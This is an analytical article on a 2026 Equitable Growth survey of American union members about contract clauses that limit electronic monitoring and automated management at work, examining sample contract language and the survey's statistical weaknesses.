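# The Equitable Growth survey of union contract protections against automated management and workplace surveillance

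## Union contracts, workplace monitoring and the origin of the survey

On 12 March 2026 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research and grantmaking organization in Washington, D.C., published a survey of American union members. The survey covered whether union contracts restrict electronic tracking at work and the software that uses tracking data to manage people, or attach duties to the use of these tools. In *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) reports that 38 percent of the 1,634 members said their contract has at least one such provision, while 42 percent said they did not know.

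Both figures record what members believe. Nobody compared the answers with the contracts themselves.

### Union contracts and the workers they cover

A union contract, or collective bargaining agreement, is a binding written agreement between a union and an employer on pay and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act sets the rules for most private companies, and a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces it. According to the NLRB's *Collective bargaining rights*, the two sides must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions until they agree or reach an impasse. After an impasse, the employer may impose terms it had already offered the union. Once a contract is in place, neither side may depart from it without the other's consent, except in extraordinary circumstances.

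That last rule gives a contract clause its value. A nonunion trucking company that promises in its handbook to warn drivers before it installs cameras can usually withdraw the promise the next year. If the same promise is in a union contract, the company needs the union's agreement to drop it. Most terms also stay in force after the contract expires, while the parties bargain over a new one. Arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a neutral outsider for a ruling, are among the exceptions. So after expiry, the company would normally still have to give notice of cameras, but the union might not be able to take a violation to arbitration.

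The law requires employers and unions to bargain but not to agree, so a union that wants a clause on tracking has to win it in negotiations. Some unions have no contract yet. The Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* notes that most new unions fail to reach a first contract within a year.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 14.7 million people belonged to a union in 2025, or 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers. The share was 20.1 percent in 1983, the first year with comparable data. Government employers had 7.3 million union members and private employers had 7.4 million, but because the private sector is much larger, its membership rate was 5.9 percent, compared with 32.9 percent in the public sector. Rates in private industries ranged from 17.8 percent in utilities to 0.8 percent in finance. Any national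 sample of union members will therefore include many teachers and few finance workers. Hertel-Fernandez's sample includes 157 members of the National Education Association, a teachers' union, and 23 people who work in financial services.

A union bargains for everyone in a bargaining unit, the group of jobs it represents, whether or not each person has joined. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group that favors unions, points out that nobody in the United States can legally be required to join one. In the private sector, a contract may still require non-members to pay a fee toward the cost of representation, though 26 states forbid this under right-to-work laws. According to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, the contract still protects workers who decline to join or who pay only the reduced fee. If a contract requires notice before new tracking software goes live,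 non-members benefit from that notice too.

Government interviewers ask whether a person belongs to a union or a similar employee association and, if not, whether a union contract covers their job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts anyone who answers yes to either question as "represented" by a union. In 2025, that was 16.5 million people, or 11.2 percent of wage and salary workers. Of these, 1.8 million, or about 11 percent, were covered by a contract but were not union members. A sample of union members excludes this group, so Hertel-Fernandez's 38 percent is a share of members, not of all workers under union contracts. The 16.5 million figure also slightly overstates the number of people with a contract, because it includes members of new unions still waiting for their first one.

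The 2025 figures cover only eleven months because a federal government shutdown stopped the October interviews. The missing month seems to have had little effect on the national totals. When the Economic Policy Institute also removed October from the 2024 data, the growth in represented workers was 439,000 instead of the published 463,000.

Government employees bargain under separate federal and state laws. In March 2025, weeks after the survey interviews ended, President Trump issued an executive order that took bargaining rights away from more than 1 million federal workers, and his administration has also canceled federal union contracts. Some of the contracts that federal employees had in mind when they answered may no longer be in force.

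### Monitoring, automated management and generative AI

Employers used computers to monitor workers well before the current wave of AI. Hertel-Fernandez traces the debate over this practice back to at least 1986, when a group of computer scientists described the spread of computerized performance monitoring and the controversy around it. Supporters said the systems measured productivity more accurately and gave organizations more control, while critics expected stress, a faster pace of work and less job satisfaction. The main changes since then are that employers collect more data, many of them continuously, and let software make more decisions with it.

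The brief gives modern examples of monitoring from several different jobs. Trucking companies fit cabs with sensors and cameras that record a driver's speed, location and attention to the road. In call centers, AI software monitors the tone, emotion and content of conversations with customers and suggests to workers in real time what to say next. Employers install programs on office computers that log keystrokes and record which applications are open. Some remote workers must also keep a camera running while software checks that they are looking at the document they are supposed to be reading.

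Hertel-Fernandez calls all of this automated management and surveillance (AMS). The term covers electronic tools that collect data on workers and software that uses the data to help decide schedules, tasks, pay or discipline. It is useful to distinguish collecting the data from using it to help make decisions.

Monitoring is the collection of data about workers. Examples include a cab camera that records where a driver is looking and a keystroke log, even if no manager ever opens it. Automated management is the use of software to make decisions about workers, in whole or in part. The software might rank drivers on the camera's data and give the best routes to those at the top, or flag a call-center worker for a warning when the worker's scores fall below a set level. A single product can do both, as when a call-center assistant scores a worker's tone and also directs the work, as a supervisor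 might, by proposing the next sentence.

A contract clause can cover surveillance but not automated management, or the reverse. A ban on cameras in the cab doesn't restrict software that assigns routes based on delivery times, and a right to contest an automated warning doesn't limit the recording that led to it. In a 2024 survey by Hertel-Fernandez, 69 percent of American workers reported some electronic monitoring, and 40 percent reported that automated systems set their schedules or tasks. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) reports the results of that survey and is the direct forerunner of the one on union contracts.

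Studies define "algorithmic management" differently, so comparing their numbers can be misleading. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term for tools that wholly or partly automate a manager's tasks, and it includes the collection of worker data even if nothing processes the data afterwards. An unprocessed keystroke log is therefore algorithmic management under the OECD's definition, but only monitoring under the narrower one used here.

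Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, raises a separate issue when an employer uses it to do the work itself. A chatbot that answers customers in place of a call-center worker threatens the job, while software that grades the worker's calls leaves the job in place but changes who, or what, supervises it. The distinction depends on how the employer uses the technology, since the same type of language model could power both the chatbot and the grading software.

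Hertel-Fernandez's question about contracts concerned electronic monitoring and automated tools for tracking workers. A clause that forbids an employer to replace staff with a chatbot would not count, so the 38 percent figure does not measure how many union contracts deal with AI in general.

### Who made the survey, and why

Hertel-Fernandez is a professor of government at Columbia University and a visiting fellow at Equitable Growth. His faculty profile, Columbia SIPA's *Alexander Hertel-Fernandez*, also lists two posts in the Biden administration, first at the Department of Labor, where he led research and evaluation, and then at the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He co-directs Columbia's Labor Lab, which partners with labor organizations and has the stated aim of building worker power. Equitable Growth, the publisher, has a broader mission, which its *Who We Are*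 describes as advancing evidence-backed ideas and policies that promote "strong, stable, and broad-based economic growth". Since its founding in 2013, it has focused on whether and how inequality affects growth. The brief does not name a funder for the interviews.

This background is a reason to read the interpretation with some care, but not to distrust the percentages, which come from interviews by YouGov, a commercial polling firm. "How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers" presents the protection as fact, but the survey recorded members' beliefs about their contracts at one moment, and Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that its design cannot show what the contracts cause. The results are also not especially flattering to unions, since more than six in ten members either reported no provision or could not say whether they had one.

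The technology questions were part of a larger project, which Hertel-Fernandez ran with Max Kiefel, a fellow at Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, and Alan Yan, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. The project's first publication, *The Varied Voice of Labor* (Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan 2025), studied how union members voted in the 2024 presidential election and what their unions had told them about politics and the economy. It and the publication on technology almost certainly draw on the same interviews, since both have 1,634 union members and the number of respondents from each large union is identical in both.

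This origin explains much of the survey's design. Ordinary polls reach too few union members to compare one union with another, so the three researchers commissioned a sample large enough to do so and set a minimum of 50 respondents for reporting on any single union. The 2026 brief gives separate results for two unions below that minimum, with 47 and 43 respondents. Surveying members suited the researchers' interest in what reaches ordinary members, but it is a less obvious way to learn what a contract says, since the contract can be read directly.

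According to the election report, YouGov conducted the interviews between 24 January and 12 February 2025, so the data are more than a year older than the brief. Equitable Growth last modified the web page on 29 May 2026.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues report 3,000 respondents, made up of the 1,634 union members and 1,366 non-union workers, while the brief reports 3,122. The difference is probably due to matching, in which a pollster keeps the completed interviews that best fit a target population and discards the rest. Hertel-Fernandez describes such a step in an endnote but does not link it to the difference. The union sample is the same size in both publications, so the difference does not affect the findings on contracts.

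Before the survey, nobody knew how many union members worked under contract provisions on workplace technology, or whether those members were aware of them. Kresge (2025), in *Negotiating Tech*, had already assembled a searchable inventory of such provisions for the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, drawing on more than 175 agreements found in a review of over 500 contracts. The inventory shows what unions have managed to negotiate. Those figures do not give the share of members protected against tracking, because one contract may cover a few dozen people and another a hundred thousand, and the inventory includes many other kinds of workplace technology.

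Hertel-Fernandez had a second puzzle, left over from the 2024 survey. Union workers were 33 percent more likely than non-union workers to report regular automated monitoring, and 82 percent more likely to report regular automated assignment of schedules and tasks. Unionized employers may use more of these tools, or union members may be better informed because their contracts oblige employers to disclose what they install. Asking members about their contracts was a sensible next step, but it could not show which explanation was right. The three technology questions that the brief describes cover what the contract requires, whether members understand how tracking tools affect their jobs, and whether they have a say over technology at work. None of them covers whether the employer uses tracking tools on the respondent at all.

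## The six contract provisions the survey asked about

Hertel-Fernandez put a single question to members about what their contracts contain. It began "To the best of your knowledge" and asked whether the current contract at the member's main job requires the employer "to do any of the following things". Members could tick several boxes. Each of the six provisions on the list referred to "electronic monitoring or automated tools for tracking workers". With that phrase cut, the wording was:

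- "Notify workers before implementing new …"
- "Explain how data collected through … will be used"
- "Limit what data collected through … be collected"
- "Give workers access to data collected through …"
- "Give workers the right to correct data collected through …"
- "Give workers the right to dispute decisions made with data collected through …"

The option on limits is ungrammatical in the original. Members could also choose "Don't know or not sure" or "None of the above".

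Most of the listed provisions concern data, including who is told about its collection, how much the employer collects, and who can see and correct it. Only the option on disputes covers the decisions an employer makes with the data, so the list covers surveillance more fully than automated management. It does not cover software that builds shift schedules from sales forecasts without tracking anyone. The options also describe duties to workers, while many actual clauses create duties to the union. If a union receives a letter about new cameras and a member never hears of it, the member has to decide whether that counts as notice.

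A hypothetical case helps distinguish the six provisions. A picker in a grocery warehouse carries a handheld scanner that records the time of every scan. One day the record shows 40 minutes without a scan, and a supervisor gives the picker a written warning for idling. The picker says a broken-down forklift blocked the aisle for 25 of those minutes and replacing a dead battery took the other 15.

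Such disputes are familiar in the trade. Teamsters for Democratic Union is a reform group within the Teamsters, the union of truck drivers and warehouse workers. Its *Fighting Work Performance Harassment and Discipline* explains that grocery warehouses use time studies to set a standard time for every picking situation. It advises stewards, the union's workplace representatives, to check whether a picker ran into obstacles that the system did not count as down time.

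Suppose the picker's contract contains one of the six provisions and nothing else that bears on the warning.

### Notice and explanation

A notice clause requires the employer to tell workers before it starts using a new tool, but does not limit which tools it may install or stop it from using the results to discipline workers. Public Services International's *Digital tools, artificial intelligence, and algorithms*, a collection of bargaining language from a global federation of public-sector unions, includes a notice clause from the Canadian Union of Public Employees. That clause requires the employer to tell the union and all employees at a monitored location, in writing, the type and location of the equipment, and it prohibits covert monitoring.

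The warehouse has probably had scanners for years to track stock. If a software update now makes them time the gaps between scans, an employer could argue that they are not a "new" tool because the scanners are the same. The model clause in *Protecting Worker Privacy*, from the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), covers such changes by requiring notice before the "introduction or expansion" of any monitoring, from cameras and GPS to keystroke logging. It leaves the number of days blank for the union's negotiators to fill in.

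With notice, the picker would have known that gaps now count and could have reported a blocked aisle when it happened instead of trying to prove it a week later. Notice alone would not cancel the warning. If the employer never gave notice, the union could also pursue the breach, but an arbitrator might order the employer to give notice in future and let the warning stand.

Explanation clauses go beyond notifying workers that a tool exists and tell them what the employer will do with the results. The amount of detail varies considerably. A British agreement from 2020, also reproduced by Public Services International, lists the purposes of forward-facing cameras in company vehicles: to understand collisions and near misses, to improve driving after them, to speed up insurance claims and to defend the company against claims by third parties. A Spanish royal decree of 2021, which put into effect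 an agreement involving the union UGT, goes further by requiring companies to disclose the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to employment.

A statement of purposes would tell the picker that the employer uses scan gaps for discipline. Disclosure of the rules might show that the software flags any gap longer than ten minutes, without subtracting time lost to blocked aisles. The rules would be far more useful for contesting the warning, but either disclosure would satisfy the survey's wording.

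The employer may still use the data for any purpose it has explained. The explanation limits the employer only if the contract binds the employer to it. If the warehouse had told workers that scan times were only for inventory, the union could fairly accuse it of going back on its word, but a duty to explain alone might not stop it from explaining a new purpose the next month.

Unions can sometimes get this information without an explanation clause. Teamsters for a Democratic Union tells stewards that they have a right to demand the tables of standard times and the worksheets behind the allowance for unavoidable delays. But the steward has to know what to ask for, whereas an explanation clause makes the employer responsible for providing the information.

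### Limits on what the employer collects

In December 2024, a group of workers who produce Google help content for the consulting company Accenture approved a contract with a limit of this kind. According to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024), the contract covers about 25 people, including writers and design analysts, and prohibits the company from monitoring their keystrokes or mouse movements.

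The contract's wording is slightly narrower than that. Accenture and Alphabet Workers Union's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* bars the employer from using "keystroke or mouse monitoring programs to track or assess an Employee". It does not mention screenshots, login times or records of open applications. A separate article leaves the employer in charge of everything the contract does not restrict, so Accenture would have a good argument that it may collect these.

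Trucking contracts limit monitoring inside the cab. The Teamsters' *ABF National Master Freight Agreement and Joint Council No. 7 Supplemental Agreement* (2024), which covers local pickup and delivery workers at ABF Freight in the San Francisco Bay Area, prohibits the company from monitoring the cab with inward-facing cameras, audio recorders, body sensors or biometric technology. The Teamsters (2023) announced a similar prohibition as a new gain in a bulletin on the company's national agreement.

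Of the six provisions, only a limit on data collection could keep the 40 minutes from being recorded, and whether it did would depend on what it covered. A ban on keystroke logging or cab cameras wouldn't help a worker who uses a hand scanner, but a ban on timing the gaps between scans would remove the basis for the warning, unless the supervisor had also seen the picker standing idle.

The survey has a single checkbox for all of these protections, so a member whose contract only bans cameras in restrooms could correctly tick the same box as a member whose contract bans all productivity tracking.

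### Access, correction and dispute

The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) contains a good example of an access clause. An employee or the union may inspect the working time recorded on the DIAD, the handheld computer that UPS drivers carry, or on any other device. On request, the company must print out an employee's hours for a disputed day. The company also agreed to provide, by January 2026, a payroll system that shows employees their start and finish times and the date and nature of any change a manager makes.

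Professional basketball players have a broader right. VICE reported that under the 2017 contract between the National Basketball Association (NBA) and its players, a player has full access to all the data that a wearable device collects on him and may stop wearing it at any time. The ABF terms for the Bay Area give access to the local union rather than the worker, and only once a disciplinary case is under way. If the company wants to use video, audio or tracking data to support discipline, it must let the union review the evidence before the hearing.

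With daily access, the picker could see whether the 40 minutes were one long gap or ten short ones, and check them against the forklift's repair log while coworkers still remembered the blocked aisle. Access just before a hearing would help the union test the employer's case but might come too late to find witnesses. Neither kind of access would require the employer to change the record or drop the warning.

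A correction clause requires changes to wrong data. The model language in IAM's memo includes a right to have personal data "rectified, blocked, or erased". The Teamsters' contract with UPS instead bars the company from altering recorded data in a way that reduces an employee's paid time without the employee's knowledge. This protects the record from changes by managers but does not entitle the worker to amend it.

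If the warehouse system had labeled all 40 minutes "idle", a right of correction might get 25 of them relabeled as an obstruction. But the employer could reasonably reply that the scanner was accurate in recording no scans for 40 minutes, and that the picker is objecting to what the supervisor inferred from the data. A right to correct data is strongest against plain errors, such as scans credited to the wrong person, and weak against an accurate record that leaves out the reason.

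The picker's main objection is to the warning, which a right to dispute decisions covers directly. The contract between Accenture and the Alphabet Workers Union has a typical version of this right. The employer needs just cause, meaning a fair and sufficient reason, for any discipline. The union can file a grievance within ten working days of when the employee learned of the problem. If a meeting doesn't settle the matter, the union can appeal to a neutral arbitrator, whose ruling is final. These terms don't mention data, but they apply to a warning based on a scanner log just as they do to one based on a supervisor's memory.

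Just-cause and grievance clauses are standard in American union contracts, which makes the survey's answers about disputes hard to interpret. On a literal reading, a large majority of members could have ticked that box, but fewer than one in five did. Most members seem either to have looked for a clause specifically about monitoring or not to have connected their ordinary grievance procedure with the question. Those who did make the connection may have ticked the box because of a clause written decades before scanners were introduced.

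A right to dispute discipline may not cover other decisions. Accenture's contract lets the employer decide how to allocate work, schedules and working methods, except where another article restricts it. If the warehouse had issued no warning but its software had assigned the picker to the slowest aisles, a union under terms like Accenture's would first have to find a part of the contract that the assignment broke.

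The right to dispute also leaves open what counts as proof. Under the Teamsters' Bay Area terms with ABF, the company may use video or tracking evidence, without a human witness, to discipline an employee for conduct such as dishonesty or "theft of time" that would justify discharge without a prior warning letter. An employer with that clause would be tempted to call the 40 minutes theft of time. The union could answer that waiting behind a forklift is not theft, but it could not object that nobody had seen the picker idle.

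### Protections missing from the list

Several clauses that would help the picker more than most of the six had no box of their own.

One provision bans discipline based solely on tracking data. Under the Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS, the company may not discipline an employee based solely on data from GPS, vehicle sensors or any later system that tracks employees' movements. The earlier version protected only drivers, and only against discharge. The contract makes an exception for dishonesty, which it defines as an intentional act or omission meant to defraud the company. Failing to remember accurately what the technology recorded does not by itself make a driver dishonest. The Teamsters (2023) told members that the new wording prevents any discipline based solely on technology, but did not mention the exception.

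The same union negotiated the ABF and UPS contracts, but their wording differs. Under the UPS wording, an employer would need evidence besides the log, perhaps from a supervisor who had seen the picker doing nothing, unless it could show an intent to defraud. The employer and the union would also argue about whether a hand scanner tracks "movements". The survey has no obvious place for a UPS member to report this protection, because it doesn't limit what UPS collects and, although it bears on disputes, it goes well beyond a right to start one.

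Human review is a related safeguard. *Lunch and Learn*, a set of training slides on electronic monitoring from the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), a large public-sector union, includes sample contract language. Under that language, someone must independently verify any automated inference, and the employer may not use the inference as the sole basis for discipline. For the picker, a person would have to find out why the scans stopped before anyone issued a warning. How much this helps depends on the reviewer. The word "independently" is important because a manager who glances at the same log and agrees with the software adds very little.

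Limits on purpose would resolve the case most cleanly. They let the employer collect the data but restrict how it may use them. IAM's model clause allows surveillance data to be used only for safety and security, not for discipline, productivity monitoring or performance reviews. According to Public Services International, Korean public service and transport workers have a comparable clause that bars employers from using surveillance records in performance assessments or as grounds for discipline. Under that clause, the warning would fail even if the scanner log showed exactly what the supervisor claimed. Sports Illustrated's *NBA teams banned from using wearables data in contract negotiations, player transactions* (2017) describes a narrower rule, which restricts the data to players' health and performance and to teams' tactics and strategy.

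Hertel-Fernandez asked whether employers must explain how they will use data and whether they must limit what they collect, but not whether they must limit how they use it (a purpose limit). A member whose contract has a strong purpose limit might select the provision on explanation, the one on collection limits, both or neither.

Clauses on retention and security govern what happens to data after it is collected. AFSCME's sample language lets the employer store monitoring data only as long as the stated purpose requires, restricts access to staff who need it, and forbids selling it or sharing it with third parties. If the warehouse had to delete scan times after 30 days, it could not use gaps from last winter to argue that the picker is habitually idle. Deletion could also hurt the picker, who might need a long record of steady scanning as a defense.

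A duty to bargain before deployment applies earlier than any of these provisions. AFSCME's sample clause prohibits the employer from introducing, expanding or modifying electronic monitoring without prior notice and bargaining. The Korean agreement prohibits monitoring equipment that records people at work unless it serves to prevent accidents, theft or similar dangers. Even then, the employer must agree with the union in advance on the purpose, period of use, content of the recordings and department in charge, and must remove the equipment when the period ends. A Canadian clause requires each employee's written consent, which the employee can withdraw at any time.

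Bargaining would have let the union raise blocked aisles and dead batteries before the first warning went out, and perhaps win an allowance for them. The right to bargain is much stronger than the right to notice, but notice is the only part of it that fits the survey's list.

The survey's options only partly cover bans on particular tools. Accenture's keystroke clause limits what the company collects, so a member could reasonably tick the box for limits, but a member who thinks of the clause as a ban might see no box marked "prohibit" and choose "None of the above". A total ban fits the options even less well. IAM's ideal clause, which the union tells negotiators to seek first, says that the employer will not monitor employees "through any means". An employer under that clause would have no new tool to announce and no data to explain, open to inspection or correct. A member could tick at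 most one box for this clause, the strictest in the memo, but two for a contract that required notice and an explanation and allowed everything else. The number of boxes ticked is therefore a poor measure of how well a contract protects the workers it covers.

### Clauses that are hard to classify

Many contracts have a general clause on new technology that was not written with surveillance in mind. The one in the Teamsters' contract with UPS applies to changes in equipment or materials that substantially alter the work, wages, hours or working conditions of a group of employees, or reduce their number. Its examples include drones and driverless vehicles. UPS must notify the union before making such a change, and must discuss the consequences with it.

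If the warehouse had the same clause, whether a member should tick the box for notice would depend on whether timing the gaps between scans was a substantial change in working conditions. A union would say that it was, because workers now risked discipline for pauses that nobody used to count. The employer would say that the work was the same as before. A careful member might leave the box blank, since the clause doesn't mention monitoring and the notice goes to the union. Another might remember that "they have to tell us about new technology" and tick it. Both answers are defensible. The ambiguity hardly affects whether UPS members count as covered, because their contract also has an access clause and limits on driver-facing cameras. But members whose contract has only the general clause would count as covered only if they ticked the box for notice.

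Old camera clauses may not cover newer tracking devices. The Teamsters' *National Master Freight Agreement* (1994), which covered much of the unionized trucking industry until 1998, had a section headed "Use of Video Cameras for Discipline and Discharge". The *ABF National Master Freight Agreement* (2023) keeps that section and its heading, but the next section now deals with "Audio, Video and Computer Tracking Devices". The negotiators evidently did not want to rely on the camera section for devices it did not name.

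AFSCME's slides show how such a clause can become outdated. The older sample clause covers surveillance cameras. Under it, the cameras are mainly for security, management may review footage to investigate specific concerns about misconduct, and an employee who faces discipline may ask to see the footage. The revised version replaces "surveillance cameras" with "electronic monitoring", which it defines to include GPS, software and AI tools.

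A video camera is a form of electronic monitoring, so a member with the older clause could tick the box for access, if a right to ask for the footage counts. Many members would not think of it, because a question about "automated tools for tracking workers" does not bring an old security camera to mind. A tick also would not show whether the contract protects the member from newer tools. The picker would have a right to ask for video of the aisle but no right to see the scanner log.

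Generative AI clauses should be easier to exclude. Suppose a newspaper's contract requires an editor to approve any article a chatbot drafts and forbids layoffs because of such articles. Neither term concerns tracking, so the correct answer is "None of the above", even if reporters value those terms more than anything on the survey's list.

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won a clause of this type in 2023. According to the text reproduced by Public Services International, a company may not require writers to use a program that generates literary material as a condition of employment. It may still require programs that do not generate text, such as those that check for plagiarism or possible copyright infringement. A plagiarism checker inspects a writer's work, so it is closer to monitoring than the text-generating programs that the clause restricts.

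An AI clause belongs in the survey if it covers tools that collect or use data about workers. If the newspaper had to give notice before introducing any AI system, the duty would cover a program that ranked reporters by how many readers they attract, and a member would be right to tick the box for notice. By early 2025 the writers' contract had made AI clauses well known, and a member who recalled only that "we got something on AI" could easily have ticked a box that the contract did not support.

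## How many members report a provision, and how far the answers can be trusted

Other problems besides ambiguous clauses make the survey's results hard to interpret. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, two in five did not know whether their contract had any of the six provisions, and some probably paid little attention to the question. These problems affect the figures for single provisions more than the headline figure of 38 percent.

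### How YouGov built the sample

YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, whose members signed up to take surveys instead of being picked at random, as Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* explains. Members earn rewards or points for each survey they complete, which gives some people a reason to hurry or lie, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026).

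To make volunteers resemble the population, YouGov matched them to government data. According to Hertel-Fernandez, it first drew a target sample from the 2022 records of the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official union membership figures. It then paired each person in the target sample with a respondent of similar gender, age, race and education. After the matching, union members from a parallel sample of employed adults were added to the union sample.

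Because such pairs are never perfect, YouGov also weighted the responses. It used a statistical model to compare respondents with the target sample on age, gender, race, education, region and full-time or part-time work, and counted the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. Finally, it adjusted the weights so that combinations of gender, age, race and education matched the target.

Neither the matching nor the weighting took account of a member's union or industry. That could matter, since reported coverage varies greatly from one union to another, but the effect on the overall figure is probably small. Members of the Service Employees International Union made up 12 percent of the respondents, and 54.5 percent of them reported a provision. If their true share of all union members were half as large, the overall figure would fall from 38 to about 37 percent. If it were twice as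 large, the figure would rise to about 40. (Both results are rough calculations from the published numbers and ignore the weights.)

With a random sample of 1,634 people, the usual margin of error on 38 percent would be about 2.4 points either way, and weighting would widen it somewhat. That margin covers only chance error from random sampling. Volunteers who match factory workers in age, race and schooling may still differ from them in how well they know their contracts or how honestly they answer, and demographic weighting cannot correct for that.

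### What the members answered

Thirty-eight percent of members selected at least one of the six provisions, 42 percent did not know, and about 20 percent answered that their contract had none of them.

Only one member in five reported lacking a provision on these tools. A majority did not report having one, but two-thirds of that majority said they did not know whether they did. Hertel-Fernandez therefore overstates the result when writing in the overview that a majority of members "report lacking provisions".

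Notification was the most common provision, at 23 percent, followed by explanation at 18 percent. Correction was the least common, at 12 percent, though the brief is inconsistent about this. Its discussion of results gives correction as the rarest provision, but its list of key takeaways gives access to data. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's separate *Appendix* also puts correction lowest of the six provisions, at 11.9 percent against 13.0 for access, among the 985 members who could say when their contract was last negotiated. The two are too close to rank with any confidence, and their order reverses among members with contracts from 2024 or 2025, at 13.8 percent for access and 14.0 for correction.

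The number of provisions each member reported shows that the 23 percent figure for notice clauses is a share of all union members, not of the 58 percent who could answer the question. Hertel-Fernandez leaves this unclear by introducing the figures for single provisions with the phrase "Of the 58 percent of union members who could answer this question". If the 23 percent were a share of that group, only about 13 percent of all members would have reported a notice clause.

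| Provisions reported | Share of all members | Share of members reporting any (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or don't know | 62.1% | – |
| 1 | 10.8% | 28% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 24% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 22% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 8% |

The 23 percent who reported a notice clause are a share of all members, equal to about 40 percent of those who gave an answer and 61 percent of those who reported any provision. Members reported an average of about 1.0 provision each, calculated from the share who reported each count, so the shares for the six provisions must add up to about 100 percent if they are shares of all members. That is consistent with the figures, because notification, explanation and correction total 53 percent and the other three provisions lie between 12 and 18 percent each. If the figures were shares of the 58 percent who gave an answer, they would have to add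 up to about 173 percent, which six provisions of at most 23 percent each cannot reach.

Hertel-Fernandez writes that most members who reported a provision reported only one or two, and that three or more were "quite rare for most unions". The first statement is narrowly true, since 52 percent of those members reported one or two. The second is too strong as a description of members, because 18 percent of all members reported three or more, which is nearly half of those who reported any. A member who knew of one provision typically knew of others, and those who reported any reported 2.6 on average.

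### The members who did not know

Hertel-Fernandez takes the 42 percent as a sign that many members "simply do not engage enough with their contracts". Some surely don't, but the question was also hard, and harder for some members than others.

A member can tick the box for notice after remembering one clause, but to tick "None of the above" with confidence, they must be sure that none of six clauses appears anywhere in the contract, including the side letters and the technology article. A conscientious member whose contract contains nothing on tracking might well answer "don't know". Labor Notes' *Help Members Know Their Contract* describes contracts as dense and legalistic, shaped by unwritten past practice and sometimes not in the first language of most of the workforce. It encourages union activists to write a short summary for their coworkers, which suggests that many members don't read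 the contract itself.

The largest unknown in the survey is therefore how many of the 42 percent who did not know have a provision. If everyone who gave a definite answer was right, actual coverage could be anywhere from 38 percent, if none of these members has a provision, to 80 percent, if all of them do. Narrowing this range would require an assumption beyond the published figures.

Thirty-eight percent of the members surveyed reported a provision, and 58 percent gave an answer other than "don't know." Excluding the don't-knows, about 66 percent reported a provision. That figure is a good estimate of the share of union members who are covered only if members with a provision and members without one are equally likely to know whether they have one.

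It helps to write this down. Let C be actual coverage, a the chance that a member with a provision reports it, and b the chance that a member without one answers "None of the above". If nobody gives a wrong answer, then

C × a = 0.38 and (1 − C) × b = 0.20.

C is 66 percent if members with and without a provision are equally likely to give an answer (a = b), 49 percent if members with one are twice as likely, and 39 percent if they are three times as likely. The lower part of the range seems more plausible than the upper part, because remembering one clause is much easier than ruling out six. One good argument against this is that a member may never hear of a notice that goes only to the union.

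The range of 38 to 80 percent assumes that members answered correctly, and wrong answers would widen it in both directions. If a quarter of the members who reported a provision were mistaken, the lower limit would drop to about 29 percent. If a quarter of those who answered "None of the above" had overlooked a clause, the upper limit would rise to 85 percent. Some members probably did overlook clauses, since so few counted their ordinary grievance procedure as a right to dispute.

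Reported coverage therefore depends on both what contracts contain and what members know about them. Suppose half the members in each of two unions have a provision, and 80 percent of those members know about it in the first union but only 40 percent in the second. Reported coverage would be 40 percent in the first union and 20 percent in the second, even though the provision is equally common in both. When Hertel-Fernandez relates reported coverage to bargaining practices and members' characteristics, he counts respondents who answered "don't know" as having no provision. He reports similar results when he leaves them out, which is some reassurance, but leaving them out also assumes that members who know are similar to those who don't.

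### Signs of guessing

Members who know more about their contract should give more reliable answers. Hertel-Fernandez asked members when their local union had last negotiated its contract, and 985 could name a year. Of these, 34.7 percent reported a provision, compared with 38.0 percent of the whole sample.

The other 649 members must then have reported provisions more often, at a rate of about 43 percent if the weights are ignored. If the 985 members made up between 50 and 70 percent of the weighted sample, the figure for the others would be between 41 and 46 percent. A gap of eight points between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

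The result is odd because the 649 include members who did not know when their contract was negotiated and members who said they had no contract in place, and so had no provision to report.

Some members may know the terms of a contract without knowing the year it was negotiated. A new hire, for example, might remember the rule on cameras from orientation but have no idea when the union won it. But the extra reports are not spread evenly across the provisions. The same subtraction suggests that about 27 percent of the 649 reported notification, compared with 21 percent of the members who could name a year. For explanation, the figures are about 20 and 17 percent, and for correction they are 12 percent in both groups. Rounding in the published numbers could move each estimate by a point or so but does not remove the pattern.

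Notification came first in the list of options, explanation second and correction fifth. Among the 985 members, the shares reporting the first five options fall in the order the brief lists them: 20.6, 16.6, 14.6, 13.0 and 11.9 percent. The only exception to this decline is the sixth option, the right to dispute decisions, at 16.6 percent. Hertel-Fernandez does not mention varying the order of the options between respondents.

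Inattentive people tend to choose options near the top of a list. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured this tendency for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, by reversing the order of the answers to 13 questions for a random half of respondents. On average, an answer gained about 7 percentage points from being listed first. That is about the size of the gap between notification and access among the 985 members. The effect may be smaller here, because Mercer's questions asked people to choose among competing answers rather than tick everything that applied. Notification may also be the most common provision because it costs employers the least. The survey can't separate these explanations, so its ranking of the provisions is weak evidence of what unions win.

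The share of members reporting each number of provisions falls steadily from one provision to five, then rises from 1.3 percent for five to 3.1 percent for all six. A few contracts do have long articles on monitoring, and a member who knows of one may reasonably assume that it includes everything on the list. Members may also tick every box because they want to look like suitable respondents or because they tend to agree with whatever a survey asks.

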